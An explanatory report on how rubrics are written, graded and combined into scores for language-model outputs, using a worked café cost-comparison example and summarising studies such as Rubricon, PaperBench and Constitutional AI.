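# Rubrics for scoring AI outputs and for revising them

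## What a rubric is, and how scoring differs from revising

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, talks and science projects. Since the early 2020s, AI developers have applied them to the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some replies are easy to check, such as the answer to a sum or code that can be run against tests. Advice, reports and letters have no single right answer, and two careful readers may well disagree about whether one is good. A rubric breaks that question into narrower ones that a reader can settle one at a time.

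People can use the same list to score a text, choose among several texts, steer the training of a model, or decide what to fix in the next draft. Scoring a text and fixing it require different information, as a small example shows.

### The café owner's question

A café owner asks a language model whether to buy an espresso machine or lease one for five years. Buying costs €12,000 plus €600 a year for upkeep. Leasing costs €290 a month, including upkeep. Over five years, buying costs €12,000 + 5 × €600 = €15,000 and leasing costs 60 × €290 = €17,400, so buying is €2,400 cheaper. Someone who has done this calculation writes five criteria and checks two drafts of the model's answer against them.

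| | Criterion | Weight | True of Draft A? | True of Draft C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Says that buying is €2,400 cheaper | 5 | no | yes |
| C2 | Recommends one option | 4 | yes | no |
| C3 | Says that the lease includes upkeep | 3 | yes | no |
| C4 | Is 200 words or fewer | 2 | yes | no |
| C5 | Claims a tax saving that the request does not mention | −4 | yes | no |

Each row holds one criterion, which is a single statement about an output that a grader can judge true or false or, in some rubrics, rate on a short scale. The grader is the person, program or model that decides, and researchers also call it a "judge" or "verifier". A verdict is the grader's decision on one criterion for one output, so the table contains ten verdicts. The weight is how much a criterion counts. The rubric is the whole list of criteria with their weights. This rubric is also a checklist, because every criterion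 in it takes a yes or no.

The rubric score is the single number that comes from combining the verdicts. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives it as a weighted average:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the output satisfies it. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths. C5 describes a fault and has a weight of −4, so this formula would give a faultless draft a score of 14/10. A simple fix is to give a draft 4 points for avoiding the fault, which makes the available total 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 18.

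Draft A then earns 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points and nothing for C5, because it contains the fault. Draft C also earns 9 points: 5 for the price difference and 4 for leaving tax alone. Both score 9/18, or 0.5.

Drafts A and C need quite different revisions. Draft A needs a price comparison added and one invented claim removed, but its recommendation, its line on upkeep and its length should stay as they are. Draft C has the sum right but needs a recommendation, a mention of upkeep, and a cut to 200 words, which will be harder with two new points to fit in. A writer who receives only "0.5" for Draft A might well rewrite the recommendation, which was fine, and leave the invented tax saving in place.

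Other drafts can tie in the same way. Five yes-or-no verdicts have 32 possible combinations, and four of those add up to 9 points. A reviser needs to know the verdicts and can't work them out from the score.

### Graders and the four uses

A word-counting program can check C4. C1 requires reading the draft, which might put the point as "you would save about €2,400 by buying", so developers often use a language model as the grader for criteria like this. The grading model receives the owner's request, the draft and the criterion, with an instruction to decide whether the draft meets the criterion, and returns a verdict. *The Rules of the Game* distinguishes the standard (the rubric) from the evaluator (the grader), which is useful because either can exist without the other. A model can mark a draft out of ten with no rubric, in which case its criteria stay hidden in its parameters, the numbers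 set by training. It can also read a full rubric and return one overall number, which saves computation but produces no separate verdicts to pass on to a writer.

Scoring is the simplest use of a rubric. A developer grades a model's answers to many requests, averages the scores and compares the average with another model's. The developer wants a single number because comparing two models across a thousand requests requires a short summary.

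Choosing the best of several outputs requires slightly less information from the score, because only the order matters. The model writes several answers to the same request, the grader scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. But the café rubric gives Drafts A and C the same score, so whoever has to choose between them must toss a coin or change the weights.

The rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and each output receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria, so in the basic version training would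 reinforce Drafts A and C equally.

In revision, a writer, human or model, uses the verdicts to see which criteria the draft failed and then writes another draft, which a grader may check again. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists this repeated refinement separately from selection among parallel outputs, although both use extra computation on a single request and can rely on the same criteria.

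*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that both scores a text and helps the writer revise it. A language model places the text on a level for each criterion, and the software combines the levels into a total out of 100. In the paper's illustration, four criteria with weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 receive levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, for a total of 56. That total is as little help to a writer as the café's 0.5, so the writer can also open any criterion to see why the text received its level, why it missed a higher one, and which edits would get it there. In an experiment with 48 participants, writers with these explanations improved their scores more than writers who had a rubric they could only read or ordinary written feedback from a language model. A language model graded the texts, and the team checked its scores against expert-annotated data and with two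 human experts, who found them well in line with their own. The result suggests that a reviser can use more than a visible list of criteria.

### Summative and formative assessment

Education researchers reached the same distinction decades earlier, starting from the trouble graders had in agreeing. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, and deliberately let them grade as they saw fit on a nine-point scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers identically. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The study did not test a way to reduce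 the disagreement, but Diederich later developed an analytical scale for student essays, which Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, dates to 1966.

By the 1990s such scales were common in American schools, where they were called rubrics. In his 1997 article *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, the educational testing specialist James Popham gave the standard description of a rubric as having criteria, descriptions of the quality levels on each criterion, and a scoring strategy. With a holistic strategy, the scorer weighs all the criteria together and gives one overall judgment. With an analytic strategy, the scorer judges each criterion separately and may or may not add up the results. The café rubric is analytic, with only two levels for each criterion.

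How a teacher uses the results is a separate matter. The terms "formative" and "summative" evaluation come from a 1967 essay on school curricula by the philosopher Michael Scriven. In the essay's German translation, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, Scriven (1972) argues that evaluating a curriculum is basically the same activity as evaluating a coffee machine. The evaluator gathers data on performance, combines them with a weighted set of scales, and has to justify the instruments, the weights and the choice of criteria. The role of the evaluation can vary, however. Formative results stay with the curriculum's developers and help them improve it. Summative results help school officials decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement over the alternatives to justify its cost.

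In *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, Clinton and Hattie (2024) retell the best-known illustration, by Scriven's colleague Robert Stake, in which evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it. They object to classifying tests themselves as formative or summative, since any test can serve either purpose.

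Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, asked why students who get regular and accurate judgments of their work often show little improvement. Sadler defines feedback strictly, so that information about the gap between actual and desired performance counts as feedback only when someone uses it to alter the gap. A summary grade is "too deeply coded" for that. To improve, a learner has to understand the standard, compare the present work with it, and act to narrow the difference, and all of these have to happen together. In the café case, the criteria supply the standard and the verdicts supply the comparison, but the writer of Draft C still has to work out what to change, because "C4: not met" does not identify which sentences to cut.

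In Clinton and Hattie's account, Scriven argued that an overall judgment of an essay can also be formative, because it can prompt improvement, and that it is often more dependable than a set of analytic scores. Sadler argued that the criteria for complex work interlock, so judging them separately tends to make the appraisal less valid. Neither argument comes with measurements, but both have some force even for a short business answer, since a draft could satisfy all five café criteria and still recommend the lease for a silly reason.

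Popham saw a further conflict. Criteria tied to one task make scoring fast and help scorers agree, but they teach students nothing they can use on the next task. When agreement and teaching value conflict, Popham would give up agreement. That advice does not transfer directly to revising a single draft, where the aim is a better answer for one café owner rather than a better student. C1 is as task-specific as a criterion can be, and it is just what the writer of Draft A needs. Among the uses of a rubric, reinforcement learning is the closest to teaching because it changes the writer. In its basic form, it works from the summary number that Sadler thought useless for learning. Sadler valued formative assessment as a way to avoid the inefficiency of trial and error, but a training run includes so many attempts that it can learn from the number despite that inefficiency.

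### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which develops Claude, used written principles both to score outputs and to revise them within one training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harmfulness. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour.

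In the first stage, the model answered a prompt, critiqued its answer under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and then rewrote the answer to address the critique. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it first named an app for the purpose, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy, then advised against the plan. The team collected four successive revisions for each prompt and trained a fresh model on them, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. A scoring model trained on human comparisons of harmlessness rated each round of revisions less harmful than the one before. The principles did not cover helpfulness, and a second scoring model, trained on human comparisons of that quality, rated the revisions less helpful than the original answers.

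The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally better than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first. So for a fault as broad as harmfulness, an instruction to remove it was nearly enough. This may not apply to Draft A, because an instruction to remove whatever is wrong would not supply the missing €2,400.

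In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the better one according to a principle from a second set of 16. The team used these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a preference model that gives any answer a single number, which served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writing the answers was given the text of a principle in the first stage but received only this number in the second. Human raters found the resulting models more harmless than both the first-stage models and models trained on human labels of harm.

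A constitution of this kind resembles a rubric but is not quite one. The model that compared the answers applied one principle to a whole pair, with no list of verdicts and no weights. Shan and Shao distinguish the two by generality. They say a constitution fixes its criteria before any request arrives, while a rubric in the narrower sense contains criteria for the request at hand. "Choose the less harmful answer" applies to nearly any pair of answers, whereas C1 applies to one café, and somebody had to read the owner's figures and do the sum before writing it.

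## Breaking a task into criteria that can be checked one at a time

Rubric writers usually start with something looser than C1, such as "works out which option is cheaper over five years, taking upkeep into account, and recommends one". To turn this into a rubric, they collect what a good answer needs, split it into single requirements, decide what would show that each one is met, remove duplicates, and test the list on answers already known to be good or bad.

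### Splitting and wording

The wish above contains three requirements, which can be checked separately as C1 (the price difference), C2 (a recommendation) and C3 (the upkeep). Drafts A and C each meet only part of the wish. A grader who must give a single yes or no for the whole wish has to either fail both drafts or pass incomplete work, and in either case the writer doesn't learn what is missing.

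*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a language model writes and repairs rubrics. Each criterion should have an explicit pass condition, test one requirement, and make sense without outside references or other criteria. The grader sees only the answer and one criterion, not the original request, so it couldn't apply "gets the price difference right" but could apply C1, which states the figure. The prompt for rubric writers in *QUBRIC* (2026) also requires self-contained criteria, so that grading never depends on what the grader happens to know.

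Splitting can also go too far. C1 could become three criteria: the total for buying, the total for leasing, and the difference. That would help locate an arithmetic error, but a draft that gave only the correct difference would answer the owner's question and still fail two of the three. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend dropping a criterion, or lowering its weight, if an answer could settle the central question correctly by another route and still fail it. They also look for answers that pass the criterion but get the central question wrong. A 150-word draft can pass C4 and be nonsense, which is a good reason to give C4 only 2 of the 18 points.

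Vague criteria need to be made specific. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a draft "shows awareness of the café's cash flow". A checkable version is "says that buying requires €12,000 at the start, or that leasing spreads the cost over five years". To meet it, a draft has to connect the money with its timing, not just mention the price. The "or" is not a problem because either statement is enough. However, the new wording is narrower, so a draft that discussed cash flow intelligently in another way would fail.

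Even a clear criterion can encourage fabrication. The owner supplied no resale figure, so a draft could meet the criterion "Gives the machine's resale value after five years" by making one up. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore check that any specific content a criterion requires is stated in the request, follows from it by ordinary reasoning, or is common knowledge. Otherwise the author drops the criterion, or rewords it so that a draft can also pass by saying that the resale value is unknown.

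Duplicate criteria are easier to deal with. If someone adds "mentions that the lease payments cover maintenance", which C3 already covers, a draft earns credit twice for the same sentence. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for generating checklists, removes duplicates automatically by grouping questions with similar meanings and asking a language model to merge each group.

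### Trying the list on good and bad answers

A list can look fine on paper and still rank answers badly. *Rubricon* begins with five draft rubrics for the same request, plus example answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. For each criterion c, the system calculates

e(c) = pass rate among the stronger model's answers − pass rate among the weaker model's answers

A criterion that all these answers pass has e(c) = 0 and doesn't help tell them apart. A clearly negative value suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average e(c), then repairs it by adding useful criteria from the other four drafts and checking that the list covers every explicit requirement in the request.

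The system then looks for flaws in its list of criteria. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion, and a separate reviewer lists the answer's faults after seeing the request and the answer but not the rubric. Relevant faults become new criteria. Next, a model writes an answer meant to be excellent by the rubric's standards, and a reviewer looks for omissions. Finally, the system removes any criterion with e(c) below −0.10 and any that a model flags as one an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

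Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubric after each step by comparing it with one written by experts. They ranked eight new answers per task with each rubric, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings and averaged it over four datasets.

| After this step | Average number of criteria | Correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting (average of five drafts) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
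| Choosing the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Borrowing from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Covering the explicit requirements | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Finding faults in weak answers that pass | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Finding omissions in answers meant to be excellent | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Checking the request for missed requirements added less than one criterion on average and did not change the correlation. The largest gain came from using the weak answers that passed. Removing about four criteria at the end also helped, so the shorter list was better. The smaller differences may be noise, since one of the four datasets has only 28 tasks. A second round of repairs raised the correlation to 0.428, still far from 1. The team recommends that experts always review the result.

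### Where the criteria come from

Zhou and Tan group methods for generating checklists into five strategies. In the direct strategy, a model writes criteria from the request, sometimes with a reference answer. The contrastive strategy derives criteria from differences between better and worse answers. Both produce a new list for every request. The other three produce one list for a whole collection of tasks. Deductive methods break down expert-defined quality dimensions, inductive methods generalise from feedback or reviews, and interactive methods extract criteria from people and models who think aloud while judging.

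*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the direct strategy, giving the model only the instruction. Before writing any criteria, the model works out what the user wants to receive, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could fail while looking relevant. It keeps a criterion only if substantively different good answers could meet it. Criteria written from the request alone may be generic or unrelated to what answers contain, a problem that *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric drift.

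Li and colleagues counter drift by showing the model an example answer while it writes the criteria, but accidental features of the example may then become requirements. *CDRRM* (2026), a contrastive method, bans names and numbers taken from an answer unless the instruction requires them. Read strictly, that ban would exclude C1, while the rule in *QUBRIC* requires this sort of detail. The source check in *Rubricon* could resolve this conflict by allowing €2,400 because it follows from the owner's figures, regardless of where the author found it.

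*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a request and a ranked set of answers, and asks what separates the better answers from the worse ones. The model writes "hard rules" for explicit requirements and "principles" for more general qualities. It then compares the answers again using the rubric, and the team discards rubrics that lead it to the wrong preference. In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, and the rubric has three hard rules and five principles. Two other grading models preferred an answer that exceeded the limit, while the system with the rubric chose the shorter one that kept to it.

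That rubric also labels "Use strong imagery and creative language" a hard rule, though it is compound and vague, and it overlaps with the principle "employ sensory-rich language". Liu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together the two models averaged 70.1 on tests of preference judgment, against 57.7 for the same base model without the training. Because both models were trained, the gain can't be credited to the criteria alone. Liu and colleagues also warn that rubrics of this kind can inherit biases from the preference data.

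Comparing drafts can also miss criteria that both drafts meet. If both café drafts mention that the lease includes upkeep, comparing them gives no reason to write C3, and a later draft that leaves upkeep out loses no points. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses this argument to support deriving criteria from the task. The prompt in *QUBRIC* addresses the problem by treating content common to both answers as probably essential. But two drafts can share a mistake, such as an invented tax saving, and the prompt would then turn that mistake into a requirement.

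Zhou and Tan's own test gives no reason to prefer contrastive checklists. On 100 pairs of answers with a known human preference, the direct checklist scored the preferred answer higher in 75 cases and the contrastive checklist in 70, which is about equal given so few pairs.

Li and colleagues built about 110,000 rubrics in stages. Several models each write criteria for a request, and another step merges them and resolves conflicts. A model then studies two of the best available answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional rather than good. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics from each version of the process and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 60.9 with rubrics from a single model's plain attempt, 63.8 with example answers and writing principles, 65.0 with several models,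 and 66.2 with the harder criteria. The last step makes the list both longer and harder, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

Harder criteria can also be unfair. To show how a criterion can be made harder, Li and colleagues replace a question about whether code is correct with one about whether it handles an edge case in time proportional to the length of the input. A correct but slower program fails the new criterion, which is fair only if the user needed speed.

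Experts in a field can write criteria that no model would produce, but writing them takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. Experts also make drafting mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry section of a professional benchmark because its expert criteria were vague or hedged and required inconsistent numerical precision. They also found that the human-written answers for HealthBench did not score highly on its rubrics.

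**Experts' comments.** Experts who have never written a rubric may still have left hundreds of comments on other people's drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments as evidence of criteria that the reviewer never spelled out. A language model reads a collection of commented drafts and proposes a first rubric. The rubric specifies when each criterion applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, and how to distinguish the criterion from neighbouring ones, with example passages and comments.

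The system then tests whether a model can use the rubric to predict comments. The model receives a draft, a highlighted passage and the rubric, writes the comment it expects, and names the criteria it used. Another model scores the prediction against the real comment from 0 to 10. Where the two differ, the system can trace the error to particular criteria, then add, split, narrow or merge criteria. After ten rounds, the team keeps the version that does best on held-out drafts. The rubric for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine, with the new ones covering problems such as misplaced content and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

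Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. In the two tasks that used comments from real reviewers, scores rose only slightly, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. In the other seven, a model had generated the comments from an existing rubric, which presumably made a rubric easier to recover from them. The score for one of these seven, the cybersecurity task, rose from 1.18 to 7.43.

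Yoshida and colleagues also tested the rubrics in revision. A model wrote deliberately poor documents in six specialist fields, then revised each one over three rounds. The team counted how many more items on a separate reference rubric the final version met than the original. The average gain was 3.41 items with no rubric, 4.03 with the first learned rubric and 4.30 with the refined one, so revising without a rubric achieved nearly four-fifths of the best gain. In health, the refined rubric raised the gain from 6.29 items to 8.07, while in education it made no useful difference (0.84 without a rubric, 0.78 with the refined one). The learned rubrics were built from comments that came from the same reference rubrics used for the final count. The test therefore shows that comments can convey criteria to a reviser, but gives less evidence about whether an independent reader would prefer the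 revised documents.

### Levels, length and grain

Whatever its source and purpose, a rubric needs some decisions about form, although the best choice can depend on the use.

Shan and Shao summarise three ways to score a single criterion. Yes/no items are easy to add up but coarse. Written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a number, and scales with a description for each level fall in between. For C4, a 205-word draft and a 900-word draft both get a "no", although one needs a trim and the other a rewrite. With a scale, they could get different scores, but someone would have to describe every level well enough for graders to agree on it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses both yes/no and graded criteria. Breaking a hard rule makes an answer unacceptable, while an answer can satisfy a principle to varying degrees.

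Li and colleagues ask their rubric-writing models for 3 to 25 criteria, yet their finished rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30. Tkachenko and colleagues want as few criteria as the task needs, because each extra one takes time to grade and adds a chance of error. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, add that unnecessary criteria may dilute the essential ones. In the café rubric, for example, C1, which covers the price difference, is worth 5 of 18 points, or 28%. Adding ten one-point criteria would reduce its share to 5 of 28, or 18%, even if nobody had decided that the price difference matters less.

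Splitting has the opposite effect. If the author replaces C1 with three criteria worth 5 points each, the cost comparison rises from 28% to 54% of the score (15 of 28 points). In a flat list, adding criteria on a subject makes it count for more, even if no single criterion is worth more points.

A tree avoids this by keeping C1 as a branch worth 5 points, with the three smaller criteria as leaves beneath it. The grader checks only the leaves. Each branch's score is then the weighted average of the scores directly below it, calculated level by level up to the top. With equal weights, each of the three leaves contributes 1/3 × 5/18, or about 9% of the total, and the cost comparison stays at 28%.

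### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI systems can reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, starting from the paper and writing all the code themselves. Checking whether a whole paper has been reproduced can take an expert tens of hours. The team therefore split that criterion into a tree of smaller ones, and kept splitting until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf (a criterion with no further subdivisions) in under 15 minutes. The resulting rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

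In one tree, a path runs from the whole paper to its methods, then to a particular model, then to that model's encoder, and ends at a requirement that the code sort reward values into 32 bins. Meeting all the requirements below a branch must mean meeting the branch itself, or the leaves would not be a fair substitute for it.

The leaves come in three types, used to check whether the submission contains the right code, whether that code ran, and whether the results match the paper's. In principle, checking the results would be enough, but a system that did most of the work without matching them would then score zero. Checking each stage separately allows partial credit while keeping every judgment a yes or a no.

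The largest rubric shows why the weights are arranged in a tree. Of its 1,963 leaves, 1,815 check whether something ran and only 22 check whether results match. In a flat list with equal weights, running code would make up 92% of the score. In the tree, people weight each requirement by its importance relative to the others under the same branch.

Each paper's rubric took many tens of hours of work. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it. The team found that the language models of early 2025 could not write reliable rubrics of this kind from start to finish. Chen and colleagues describe a later system, Qworld, that automatically expands a question into a tree of yes/no criteria.

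Grading also required a model. The team's chosen model cost about $66 per submission and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement. It had access to the paper and related parts of the rubric, so the leaves did not have to be as self-contained as those in *Rubricon*. Starace and colleagues expect better graders to need less splitting, so how finely to split a task depends partly on the grader. They also say that many other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid.

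Even at this depth, the tree does not record which leaves depend on which, although matching a result depends on having run the right code. For one AI system, scores on the code leaves alone correlated only weakly with scores on the full rubric (0.48), so code that looked right to the grader was a poor guide to whether the whole replication had worked.

### What splitting loses

Suppose a café draft says buying is €2,400 cheaper, then recommends leasing because it costs less. The draft contradicts itself but meets both C1 and C2. Neither criterion covers the contradiction, so a grader who checks them one at a time has no reason to notice it. Sadler described this interlocking of criteria.

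A rubric's author can add a criterion for how parts of the answer relate, such as "the reason for the recommendation agrees with the cost figures". Splitting a request into parts usually doesn't produce such criteria, so someone has to consider the whole answer and ask what could go wrong with it.

Yes/no questions about a whole text can track expert ratings fairly well. Zhou and Tan used two methods, one deductive and one interactive, to build checklists for four qualities of summaries, then compared the checklist scores on 100 summaries with expert ratings. For coherence, the correlation was 0.69 with the deductive method and 0.76 with the interactive one. Both methods did worst on relevance, at 0.54 and 0.61. Both started with the four qualities already named, so the result is little evidence of how well a checklist would work if its author never thought of coherence.

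Faults that nobody listed are harder to guard against. Starace and colleagues could not rule out loopholes even with hundreds of leaves per paper. The weak-answer step in *Rubricon* is a sensible way to look for them, but it may miss poor writing. The model that writes the weak answer has instructions to make clarity, organisation and tone as poor as the rubric allows, while the reviewer has instructions to ignore general problems of style, tone and formatting. The reviewer could therefore raise no objection to a rambling café memo with every figure in place, and the rubric would gain no criterion against rambling.

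## Grading each criterion and combining the verdicts into a score

A grader applies the finished list to a draft one criterion at a time, then combines the verdicts into a score. Choices made at either step can change the score of the same draft. In the café example, a third draft, Draft B, says that buying is €2,400 cheaper, recommends buying, stays within 200 words and doesn't claim a tax saving. It fails only C3, because it never mentions that the lease includes upkeep.

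### Reaching a verdict

A word-counting program gives the same verdict on C4 every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas language models can be bad at judging length. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software library for grading with rubrics. In one of its tests, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the grading model identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

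Programs fail when the wording can vary, as it can for C1. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, uses a language model to grade 90 of its 100 tasks because exact text matching is often too brittle for free-form answers.

A grading model can receive all the criteria at once or one at a time. In *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark for web search, the grader gets the question, the answer and the full checklist, and returns a yes or no with a brief explanation for every item. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, used a separate request for each of about 41,000 criteria.

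Grading each criterion in a separate request costs more because the grader has to read the draft again each time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three recent models both ways in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, and grading all the criteria in one request cost between 18% and 45% less. The argument for separate requests is that a grader that has just answered yes on four criteria may be more likely to answer yes on the fifth.

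Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found a large effect of this kind. They used yes/no questions to grade how well answers followed instructions, and measured how similarly the grader and human experts ranked the answers, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o reached 0.46 with separate requests and 0.17 with a single request. Llama 3.1 showed almost the same drop, and verdicts in single requests were heavily skewed towards "yes". The differences were much smaller for essays, and in a few cases agreement was higher with the single request.

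Other tests give less reason to worry. In a pilot for *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) saw no noticeable difference between the two modes and grouped their questions to save money. For the three recent models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the comparison with cheaper alternatives also came out much the same in both modes. Since the effect depends on the model and the task, it makes sense to try both modes on a few drafts that people have already graded.

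The instructions can ask the grader to quote the relevant passage before deciding, so that the quotation can influence the verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can only justify it. For C3, the grader would look for a sentence about upkeep and find one in Draft A but none in Draft B. C5 is harder to document because the only evidence that a draft avoids a fault is that no passage contains it.

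There is little evidence that asking for reasons makes verdicts more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared two established methods that rate texts on a numerical scale, one of which asks for a short justification before the rating. The justification raised the correlation with human ratings for some of the 12 grading models and lowered it for others. Reasons are still useful when a writer will read them. Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason with every verdict in *Autorubric*, but warn that it may be a rationalisation and doesn't replace human review.

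A model can give different verdicts when it grades the same draft more than once. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 529 judgments after eight days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict 97% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 80%. A majority vote over several runs can remove some of this randomness, but it won't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

Combining votes from different models helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. The same study included Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the rating-scale criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

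*FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three grading models with three human experts on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports. Where the models disagreed, the experts also disagreed in 60% of cases. A split vote among the models therefore marks a verdict that a person should check or a criterion that needs rewording.

*Autorubric* combines several remedies for known weaknesses of model graders. The software grades each criterion separately and shuffles the levels of a scale to counter a preference for options in certain positions. It also supports panels, lets the grader answer "cannot assess", and can show the grader a few examples with correct verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested many of these settings on 80 of their chatbot conversations. The default settings, with shuffling and examples, improved exact agreement with the reference labels by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash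 and GPT-5.4 nano, and by 0.2 points for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of model mattered far more, with agreement of 60% for Gemini, 51% for GPT-5.4 nano and 19% for Llama. A panel of all three reached 57%, which was worse than Gemini alone and cost more.

### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the fraction of criteria met, which *MARCA* and *CheckEval* both use. If avoiding the fault in C5 counts as meeting it, Draft A scores 3/5, Draft B 4/5 and Draft C 2/5. This formula counts the word limit as much as the price difference, which is why most rubrics weight their criteria.

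With weights, someone has to decide what to do about faults. Let P be the total of the positive weights (14 in the café rubric) and N the total size of the negative ones (4). Let R be the points for the positive criteria that a draft meets, minus the points for the faults it contains. Then:

R for Draft A = 4 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 5

R for Draft B = 5 + 4 + 2 = 11

R for Draft C = 5

The rule from the start of this report, which counts an avoided fault as points earned, is

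S = (R + N) / (P + N)

and gives Draft A 9/18 and Draft B 15/18. The other common rule subtracts faults and divides by the positive points alone:

S = R / P

It gives Draft A 5/14 and Draft B 11/14. *Autorubric* uses this version and raises any negative result to zero. The strict rule gives 1 to a draft that meets every positive criterion and avoids every fault, and 0 to all others.

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | B's lead over A |
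|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met, no weights | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weighted share, leaving out C5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Avoided faults count as earned | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Faults subtract, divided by positive points | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Strict: everything must pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything but one must pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The verdicts are the same in every row, yet B's lead over A ranges from zero to the full scale. Leaving out C5 gives Draft A a respectable score, because its invented tax saving no longer lowers it.

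The two rules that penalise faults both depend only on R, so for a single rubric they put drafts in the same order, and Drafts A and C tie under both. Subtraction makes the gaps between scores larger, here by a factor of 18/14. The exception comes from raising negative scores to zero. A draft that contains the fault and meets only C4 has R = −2, and one that contains the fault and meets nothing has R = −4. Subtraction gives both drafts zero, while the other rule gives them 2/18 and 0.

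However, the choice of formula can change which model has the higher average over many requests. Suppose model X beats model Y by 3 points on a rubric with P = 10 and N = 10, and loses by 2 points on a rubric with P = 10 and no faults. Subtracting points for faults puts X ahead overall, since 3/10 is more than 2/10. Counting avoided faults as earned points puts Y ahead, since 3/20 is less than 2/10. A benchmark's ranking can therefore depend on its scoring formula, which few readers will check.

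Giving points for avoided faults also rewards an empty response. It contains no claim of a tax saving and has 200 words or fewer, so it scores 6/18, or 0.33. If faults subtract points instead, it scores 2/14, or 0.14, all for brevity.

An answer of "cannot assess" needs its own rule. If Draft B said the lease was "all-in", the grader might be unable to tell whether that covers upkeep. Counting C3 as failed gives Draft B 15/18, but skipping it also removes its 3 points from the total, which gives Draft B a perfect 15/15.

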